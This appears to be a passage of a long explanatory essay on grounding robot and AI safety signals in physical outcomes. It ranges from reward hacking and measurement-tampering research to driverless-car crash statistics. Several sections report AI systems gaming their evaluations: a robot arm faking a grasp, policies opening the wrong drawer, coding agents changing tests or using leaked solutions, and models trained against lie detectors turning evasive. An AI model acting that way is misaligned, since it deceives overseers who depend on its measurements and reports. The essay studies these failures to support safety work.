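The best-known case from robotics is a simulated arm from 2017 that was meant to grasp an object. Researchers showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to their answers, and the arm learned to maximise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the arm moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the false grasp's success to the judges seeing the scene from a single viewpoint. The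 researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

Many robot programs now replace the human judge with a learned reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. *CriticHack* (2026) examines the two checks that engineers usually rely on before trusting a reward model, which are that it scores successes above failures and that the robot succeeds more often as training proceeds. A reward model can pass both checks while also making the robot do the wrong task more often. When the researchers used a reward model called Robometer to train a robot policy to open a drawer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but cases of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9, so other failures must have fallen by about 21 points. The same training with the simulator's own record of task completion raised only the successes. The effect also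 appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 for the right drawer, 0.6 for the wrong one and 0.1 for an arm that gets nowhere. It ranks every success above every failure, so its AUC is 1. But in most of the untrained policy's failures the arm gets nowhere, and the policy gains 0.5 by turning one of those into a wrong drawer. The incentive to produce an outcome depends on how it scores compared with the outcomes it would replace. A single AUC doesn't show this, but engineers can check it before training by running the initial policy and looking for a kind of failure that scores well above the others.

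Faulty sensors create the same opportunity. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated robots whose reward contains a deliberate flaw. One flaw imitates failures of motion sensors in legged robots and adds false reward when the robot makes hard contact at speed. Another adds reward whenever the robot reaches a certain region, as if it were holding down a button. Random movements almost never reach that region, so a check against a log of them would probably miss the flaw. But a standard learning algorithm consistently found and exploited it once an episode's goal happened to lie inside the region.

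### The case for asking the model

A better sensor or a better judge could in principle fix all of these failures. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that this will not always be enough. The paper belongs to alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It describes a vault that guards a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner searches for the sequence whose predicted video looks best to human judges. Wang's robot uses the same combination of world model and planner. In some sequences a thief gets the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it, and the judges rate these sequences as highly as real successes.

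To predict that false camera image correctly, the model has to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the model in some sense "knows" about the tampering, and that this knowledge would be better evidence than the camera if someone could extract it. Ensemble disagreement would not help detect the tampering, because the model may predict the camera image with high confidence.

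To get at this knowledge, they start with a reporter, an extra output of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It learns from simple cases in which people know the answer. But two different kinds of reporter fit those cases equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, so training on cases that people judge correctly can't distinguish them.

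One proposed remedy rewards reporters for varying their answers more, because a human simulator answers "yes" both when the diamond is safe and when it merely looks safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that varies its answers at random.

The reporter is trained on outcome labels, so it is a grounded signal even though it reads a model's internals. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether labels from easy cases carry over to hard ones. The argument also assumes that the model predicts well. The world model that left out the satellite's fuel contained no information about fuel, and the one trained without slippery floors did not represent the floor as slippery.

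### Detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of this problem experimentally. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" alter a list that starts out containing a diamond. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and the list's printed description. All three indicate a diamond both in real positives, where the diamond is there, and in fake positives, where it is gone.

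The detector has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, in which they may not. It has no labels showing which positives are fake. Its score is the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

One of the methods looks for traces of failed tampering:

1. A language model learns to predict all the measurements.
2. A small classifier reads that model's internal values and learns to separate cases in which the measurements contradict each other from trusted cases, in which they agree. A contradiction suggests that someone altered one measurement and missed another.
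3. The researchers apply the classifier to the cases in which every measurement is positive. Those that resemble the contradictory cases are probably fake.

On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four comes close to a classifier trained on the true answers, and in another that all four nearly match it. A second dataset contains stories about an AI system that has to earn a profit and sometimes fakes one. There, the methods that read internal values helped but stayed far below a classifier trained on the true answers, and some baselines had AUCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank faked profits above real ones. In the most realistic dataset, where the task is to judge from test results whether a program is correct, the simple baselines did better than the new methods. The researchers consider the diamond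 programs the least realistic of the four datasets. They also wrote the discrepancies between measurements and outcomes themselves, so no model in the study tampered with anything.

In a later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, members of the same team argue that tampering should be easier to detect than most hidden knowledge. They reason that without tampering, the measurements are sufficient to determine the correct answer, so a detector doesn't also have to correct errors from other causes. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of tampering.

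More recent results are mixed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a language model when reliable labels exist only for easier tasks, or not at all. They made the data harder in three ways, and no method did reliably well on any of them.

- Some datasets contained a feature more conspicuous than truth, such as a statement's political leaning. Most methods picked up the conspicuous feature.
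- Some training sets were lopsided, for example with 99% harmless computer commands and 1% malicious ones.
- Some questions had no factual answer, and a good method should have expressed little confidence about them.

Combining several methods helped only partly. The imbalanced data are the most relevant to machines, because almost every moment in a robot's log is safe.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. Researchers inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then checked how much of that belief a single direct question about the probability recovered. For the best models, the one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance, and for weak models much less. But it predicted only the model's other responses, which can be consistent and still wrong, or consistent only until training rewards a different answer.

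### Evidence that training does not touch

Christiano and colleagues agree that it is good to have many independent sensors, but they consider it dangerous to depend on adding ever more of them to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once, and the researchers want a method that works in the worst case. The maker of a warehouse robot can accept a weaker guarantee, and another sensor helps a lot with that.

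Suppose the robot with the glass door gets an ultrasonic sensor that detects nine out of ten glass paths, and the planner uses the smaller of the two readings. With 50 candidates, the collision rate falls from 39% to 5%, and with 200 it falls from 87% to 18%. The second sensor reduces collisions, but they still become more likely as the number of candidates grows. It also has to fail in different places from the first, so a camera that looks through the same glass would add nothing.

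An audit after the fact is harder to satisfy by accident. If someone inspected the shelves and the robot's bumper every evening, no choice of path would hide a dent. But audits come too late to prevent the first collision, and they need many runs to rule out rare harms. After 300 runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still about 1%.

Engineers can also hold some signals back from training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, describes a protocol in which the judge used for training scores the policy at regular points, followed by a panel of judges not used in training. A policy that has really improved passes both checks, but the panel fails one that has only learned to raise the training judge's score. According to the survey, hardly anyone has studied how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned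 judge before the score stops reflecting how well the policy does the task, and most claims that a judge is robust come from its own developers.

The panel stays useful only if engineers don't optimise against it. If they use it to pick the best of ten equally good versions of a policy, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.5 times the typical error, for the same reason as with the 50 paths.

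Training against a detector can produce a deceptive model. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector labelled the training data for language models. Under one training method, when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the model answered the vast majority of questions deceptively. Under another, deception also increased as the detector got worse, but remained far less common.

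Commenters on the post about tampering detection also worry that if training penalises whatever the detector flags, the highest-reward behaviour left may have most of the effects of tampering without meeting the detector's definition of it. The reply is that tampering may look so different from honest success inside the model that a fixed detector would be enough. No experiment has settled this, so for now a tampering detector seems safer as a monitor than as part of the reward.

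### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Wang writes that the three principles from the simulated room apply directly to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper supports this with a table of correspondences, but not with an experiment on a language model.

| Robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | Token entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens |
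| Collision record | Record of a harmful or false answer |
| Lidar distance and time-to-collision | An automatic check, such as a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer |
| Collision classifier | Reward model, a network trained to score answers |

The first row is reasonable. Entropy can be high because two wordings are equally good, and low for a false statement that appeared often in the training text. Some internal signals can still be useful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve with model size.

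The comparison between unit tests and lidar is weaker because code can pass a test without being correct, whereas a distance of zero means contact. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A language model that works on code may also be able to change the test, while Wang's robot can't alter its lidar. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to its own evaluator to study how reward hacking develops.

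The last row mixes two kinds of label. Wang's collision classifier learned from collisions, but the networks Wang cites as precedents for outcome-trained reward models learned from human preferences. These precedents include the 2017 research that produced the grasping arm. Preference labels record what people thought of what they saw, which is the kind of feedback the world-feedback workshop's organisers wanted to get beyond.

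Models also exploit automatic checks, which were supposed to be the more robust alternative. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents (language models that write and run code on their own), cites reports from 2025 of leading models earning reward on coding and optimisation tasks without doing the intended work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as finding leaked information about the original solution, changing the tests, or writing code that fits only the visible tests.

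Such cases are hard to count reliably because someone usually has to decide afterwards what was cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known shortcut in each task, so a program can record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 coding tasks, with 2,225 recorded attempts, and also examines whether agents cheat less when they are told more about the planted shortcut.

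The defences resemble those for physical sensors and put the check beyond the agent's control, as a lidar already is. In *Multi-step SWE*, the grader rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the reward file. The reward is zero unless all the tests run. Some tasks add altered versions of public tests, so memorised answers fail. The designers also attacked their own graders during development to find weaknesses.

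The correspondence holds best for Wang's negative claim, that an internal quantity such as entropy isn't a safety signal until someone has checked it. The positive claim needs a qualification, for robots too, because a check that agrees with outcomes before training may stop agreeing during training. Engineers therefore have to repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

### Judging steps instead of results

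Tests of the final result also miss how the system got there. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a repair to a program can pass every test even though the agent copied it from the original fix. An arm that scrapes a vase along a wall before setting it neatly on the shelf would also pass a check of the vase's final position. The alternative is to supervise the steps by having a person or program judge each action, or the record of all of them. *The Verification Horizon* does this with an automated review of its agents' behaviour.

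Judging a system's steps can catch harm done along the way. It can also restrict the system to actions its overseers understand, which would rule out the plans that Christiano and colleagues worry about. They consider this approach, but are concerned that systems that search for incomprehensible plans may be very effective, so somebody will build them anyway.

However, the judge that scores each step is also a measurement, and a policy can exploit it. Opening the wrong drawer scored highly because it looked like progress. A sequence of acceptable steps can also end badly. A car driving toward a wall within the speed limit breaks no rule about individual steps until it is too late to stop, unless the rules account for stopping distance.

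Control engineers can check individual actions while still grounding safety in physical outcomes. A barrier filter checks every action against a rule based on the distance to a physical failure and what the machine can still do to avoid it. Programmers have no comparable formula for how far a half-finished code repair is from failure, so anyone supervising a coding agent's steps has to rely on the judgement of a person or another model.

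## When is it practical to ground safety in outcomes?

A barrier filter needs a measurable distance to failure and a known way to avoid it. Many machines lack one or both. In general, grounding a safety signal in outcomes is practical if:

- someone can define the harm, and a sensor can detect it
- the harm, or an event that reliably precedes it, happens often enough to learn from
- somebody can afford the failures or simulate them
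- the result arrives in time to be useful
- the machine has a safe action to fall back on
- the place where the machine works resembles the place where the data came from

The robot in Wang's simulated room comes close to meeting all of these conditions, which partly explains why measured distance worked so well there.

### Hazards that a sensor misses

Heat is as easy to define as contact, but an ordinary camera can't detect it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained latent safety filters to make a robot arm lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72 °C. One filter received only ordinary camera images, while another also received infrared images, which show temperature. Over 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the filter without it left the pan on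 the hotplate in 17.

The infrared camera automatically supplied good labels, but they didn't prevent this. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how. The camera-only world model couldn't connect lifting the pan with a lower risk of overheating, so training inside that model gave the backup policy no incentive to lift it.

Accuracy would have hidden much of the problem because most moments were safe. A simple classifier labelled 87% of moments correctly using encoded images from the ordinary camera, compared with 97% for infrared, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%, compared with 98%. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the uncertainty about the label an image removes. They estimate that the ordinary camera removed 22% of it and the infrared camera 80%.

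The robot may need the extra sensor only during training. A third filter received ordinary images, but its world model was trained to predict the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Because ordinary images don't show temperature, it tended to lift the pan earlier than the infrared filter did, and at less consistent temperatures.

A camera can also show a harm clearly, but only after it has happened. In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed any spilled grains but not whether the bottle was full, which a touch sensor on the gripper could help reveal. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one, while the model with touch made this mistake once.

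Kim and colleagues then used those 50 spills to set a conformal threshold for each model, aiming to let through at most 12% of spills. The version with touch and the camera-only version both spilled rice in 14% of new trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the version with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. Calibration kept the spill rate the same without touch, but the robot refused more harmless pours.

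### Harms that depend on context

An infrared camera solves the problem of the wax because heat is a physical quantity, but no sensor measures whether an action was right in its context. A care robot holding a patient's arm still may be steadying it for an injection the patient has agreed to, or restraining a patient who wants to leave, and the force readings could be the same. A robot that sets a hot pan on a low table has not hit anything, but the pan is dangerous if a toddler lives there.

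Physical limits on force and distance remain useful in such cases, but they cover only part of the harm. Information about whether the patient agreed has to come from a person or a record. Someone also has to judge afterwards what the action meant in order to label the outcome, so outcome labels share some weaknesses of human feedback. These difficulties may rarely matter for a warehouse robot, but they could be the larger part of the problem for a robot in a home.

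### The rule of three

A robot that drops one sweet in every ten attempts produces plenty of failures to learn from. Road deaths are so rare that even a large fleet may go years without one, which is weak evidence of safety unless the fleet has driven very far.

The rule of three shows how weak. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

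(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The rule can be applied to driving by treating each mile as a trial. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower. A single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles.

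Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none.

Measuring the rate of less severe crashes takes much less driving. The human rates below, except the death rate, come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes crash rates for human drivers in the same areas.

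| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death (national rate) | 0.011 | 275 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |

Engineers can therefore learn about injuries roughly 350 times faster than about deaths. They could also count near misses and harsh braking, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends as evidence for supervised driving systems. But it is uncertain how well near misses predict crashes. Injury crashes are a safer choice because injuries are themselves a harm, though they may be a poor guide to deaths if fatal crashes have different causes.

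### What driverless fleets have shown

American operators of self-driving cars must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so nearly all the evidence on crash rates is about Waymo.

The main study from outside Waymo is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published an earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and Waymo updates its figures regularly.

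| Who wrote it | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million | about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo) | 56.7 million | human crash rates from state records | largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |
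| Waymo, to June 2026 | over 270 million | human crash rates in the same five areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The rule of three doesn't apply to the Waymo figures because they combine deaths with serious injuries, even though by June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly the distance the rule requires for deaths. The national death rate would also be a poor comparison because it includes deaths on motorways and country roads.

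The figures for serious injury are still strong evidence. Waymo's data to March 2026 imply three serious-injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance.

IIHS had fewer crashes to analyze. Its estimate of a 68% reduction is based on 64 driverless crashes, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 59% and 75%. Its researchers also had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but not a crash in which someone complained of pain and then left. IIHS analyzed the data independently, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo.

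The two sets of results differ most in Austin. IIHS found a crash rate there 4% higher than that of human drivers, though from a small sample, while Waymo found 79% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. The two sources count different events over different periods. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which can raise the human rate if those parts are more dangerous. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

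Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the overall driving population. Compared with the newest human-driven vehicles, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo took part in this research too, with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

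Tesla's figures for supervised driving show why the comparison group matters. Tesla compares them with average driving, which includes many older cars without modern safety features. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* suggests that manually driven Teslas, which have those features, would be a fairer comparison.

### When the label measures something else

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The comparison can therefore include every operator, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about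 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind.

That ratio may help to explain Waymo's weakest result, a drop of only 48% in front-to-rear injury crashes between vehicles. These made up nearly half of its injury crashes up to March 2026. If Jang's pattern applies to them, another driver usually hit the Waymo car from behind.

Jang also found two ways in which crash labels can mislead. One is that a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash for these fleets, because operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. The reports contain 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

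Empty cars also explain part of the difference in injury rates. About 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody on board, so the driverless car had no passengers to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

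A rough calculation suggests this doesn't overturn Waymo's result. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, from 0.71 to about 1.1 per million miles, the reduction would still be about 72%. The adjustment is uncertain because trips with passengers may take different routes at different times, and Jang's crashes come from several operators.

### Can anyone afford the failures?

Spilling rice does almost no harm, so Kim and colleagues could record 650 pours and then spill rice another 50 times to set a threshold. Researchers can't collect collisions with pedestrians this way, so they usually simulate them.

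Testing in a simulator or on a track can quickly expose an immature system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on a University of Michigan track for *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They reported 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about one every 330 miles, and put this at about 1,000 times the average human rate. At that rate, engineers can soon collect hundreds of labelled failures without endangering anyone in traffic.

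Labels from a simulator are most reliable when the harm follows from well-understood mechanics, such as a robot falling on level ground, and less reliable when it depends on how people behave. In the simulations of junctions in Leeds, for example, counting crashes directly gave either none or thousands a year. A simulator also can't produce failures that its designers left out.

Engineers can sometimes avoid failures altogether by measuring how close a machine is to its limit. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that explores an unknown place and learns a safety function, such as the steepness of the ground, from measurements along the way. They assume this function changes only gradually. Suppose a rover tips over on slopes above 20°, and the slope changes by at most 2° per metre. If the rover measures a slope of 12°, all the ground within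 4 m is safe.

To count a new place as safe, the method also requires that the rover be able to return from it to its starting area without crossing unsafe ground, even if it skids. Shinde and colleagues use a statistical model's uncertainty to decide where to measure next and to limit the chance of a violation. Unlike in Wang's experiment, this uncertainty is about the hazard itself.

The approach fails at a cliff edge, where the slope changes abruptly. It also assumes that the robot starts somewhere safe and that its state and the probability of each skid are known.

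### Does the result arrive in time?

An outcome label is useful for training even if it arrives late, but a running machine needs a warning early enough to act on. The sight of spilled rice can't serve as that warning because the spill has already happened. The infrared reading can, because the wax heats gradually, and the filter learned to lift the pan early enough to allow for melting that continues after the pan leaves the hotplate.

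Crash records arrive much later. In July 2026, IIHS published its results for crashes up to the end of 2024. Waymo requests police reports for serious injuries and lists a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. By the time the records are available, the operator may have replaced the software that was driving.

A car has to decide when to brake using signals that are faster than crash records, such as distance or time-to-collision, but the records can show whether those signals have been preventing harm. An operator that changes its software every month needs another check for new versions, because past crashes involved the old ones.

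### Is there anything safe to do instead?

A warning is useful only if the machine can respond to it safely. A slow warehouse robot can usually just stop. But a drone that switches off its motors falls, and an arm that freezes while holding a hot pan over someone's hand increases the risk of a burn.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the fallback controller. In the paper's simulations, a robot learns to walk or run. Engineers define a safe region by how far the robot's height and tilt are from those of an upright stance. When the robot leaves this region, a separate recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it back.

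Some of the recorded actions belong to the recovery controller, which creates a problem for learning. SafeExplorer updates the robot's policy only on actions the policy chose, but still counts what happened afterwards. It also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only when a recovery succeeded.

| Simulated robot | Falls in ordinary training | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the recovery controller's own training |
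|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is fairer for anyone who doesn't already have a recovery controller. The ant's figures imply that its controller fell roughly 18,000 times while learning to stay upright. Several training runs can reuse the same controller, and falls in a simulator do no damage, but a controller trained in a simulator also has to work on the real robot.

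The method's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Another learning method, which has no recovery controller and trains under a limit on falls, had about as few falls as SafeExplorer with the ant (838) and the cheetah (17), but it earned less than half as much reward with the ant. On Go1 it had 37,364 falls, more than ordinary training.

The ant's recovery controller succeeded in only 70% to 91% of attempts in one test. Two other methods of learning alongside the same controller led to more falls than training without it. SafeExplorer still worked, mainly because it excluded failed recoveries from the examples it imitated. But with a two-legged walker and worse controllers, SafeExplorer led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a controller prevents a fall before training anything else with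 it.

### Does the new place resemble the old one?

Waymo's results come from several years of driving in a few cities, and they are most informative about further driving in those cities. Even among them, the reduction in injuries relative to human drivers varies. Waymo's injury rate differed modestly between San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.70 and 0.91 per million miles, but the human rates were 7.25 and 2.42. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles. Forecasting the reduction in a new city requires the local human rate as well as Waymo's.

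Some conditions are missing from the outcome data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the cities in its data have no significant snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars are restricted to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. An 82% reduction on those streets is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on an icy country road, where braking distances and other drivers' behaviour both change.

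The same condition applies to small machines. Kim and colleagues' threshold for the rice bottle limits spills only if new pours resemble the 50 used to set it. A heavier grain or a wider bottle neck would require resetting the threshold with new spills. An internal signal can help by flagging unfamiliar situations, but it can't measure how dangerous they are.

### How many collisions does a signal check need?

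If these conditions hold well enough, an engineer can test a candidate signal against outcomes before using it. Wang proposes checking the signal on a batch of labelled cases not used in training, and rejecting it if its absolute correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 or, for yes-or-no outcomes, if its AUC is below 0.65.

Wang writes that ensemble disagreement would fail, with a correlation of 0.108 and an AUC of 0.60. The correlation doesn't belong in this test, because it was measured against nearness to an obstacle rather than collisions.

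Correlation is also the wrong measure when collisions are rare. Suppose a signal is normally distributed with the same spread in cases with and without a collision, and separates the two well, with an AUC of 0.90. If half the cases are collisions, the signal's correlation with the label is 0.67. If 2% are, the correlation drops to 0.25, and the rule would reject the signal.

The AUC doesn't depend on how common collisions are, but a batch with few collisions gives an imprecise estimate of it. Suppose a batch of 1,000 cases includes 20 collisions, and the signal's measured AUC is 0.60. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.73. The signal may be useless, or its AUC may be well above the threshold, and 20 collisions are too few to tell which.

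The next table shows how often different signals would pass with a batch of this size.

| True AUC | Chance of passing at 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 23% |
| 0.70 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 99% |

The rule works well for useless signals and strong ones. For those in between, it wrongly accepts or rejects nearly one in four.

Adding safe cases barely narrows the AUC's confidence interval, which would still be about 0.47 to 0.73 with 20 collisions and a million safe cases. To show that a signal with a measured AUC of 0.60 has a true AUC below 0.65, an engineer needs about 140 collisions. At a 2% collision rate, that means 7,000 cases, though the engineer can keep every collision and label only a sample of the rest. Successive moments before the same crash are nearly identical, so they count as one collision.

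Wang doesn't report how many collisions the AUC of 0.60 is based on. If there were 52, the number in 200 episodes without a risk term, the interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.68. The test would then be inconclusive for the signal Wang uses to illustrate it.

A better rule would have the engineer accept the signal if the whole interval is above the threshold, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise collect more data or treat the signal as unproven.

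Checking a warning signal after release becomes harder as the machine becomes safer, because there are fewer failures to test it against. At the 1% collision rate of Wang's best robot, 140 collisions would take 14,000 episodes. At Waymo's rates, 140 injury crashes take about 200 million miles, which its fleet has already driven, but 140 crashes with serious injury or death would take about 10 billion miles. Waymo could test a signal against injury crashes, but would have to assume that the result carries over to the worst ones. Even a signal that passes needs retesting once a planner acts on it.

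### Which signal suits which conditions

More than one row of this table can apply to the same machine. A delivery robot might use measured distance for walls, a trained predictor for falls on stairs, and an internal signal for places it has never seen.

| Conditions | Signal they favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor measures the hazard early enough to act, and a safe action exists | direct measurement | lidar distance to a wall, infrared for a hot pan |
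| The harm is too rare to count, but a commoner event tracks it | precursor, checked against the harm as records accumulate | injury crashes as a guide to deaths |
| No formula measures the hazard, but people or sensors can label failures, and the failures are cheap or easy to simulate | trained predictor | spilled sweets, falls of a legged robot |
| The hazard is hidden at run time, but an extra sensor can reveal it during training | trained predictor with a cautious threshold | wax temperature with an ordinary camera |
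| A grounded signal covers the known failures, but unfamiliar situations are likely | internal signal as a supplement, with a safe way to stop | a robot arm at a Jenga tower |
| The harm is severe, and no signal gives a timely warning or no fallback works | no autonomous operation | a driverless car on icy roads that its sensors and tests have never covered |
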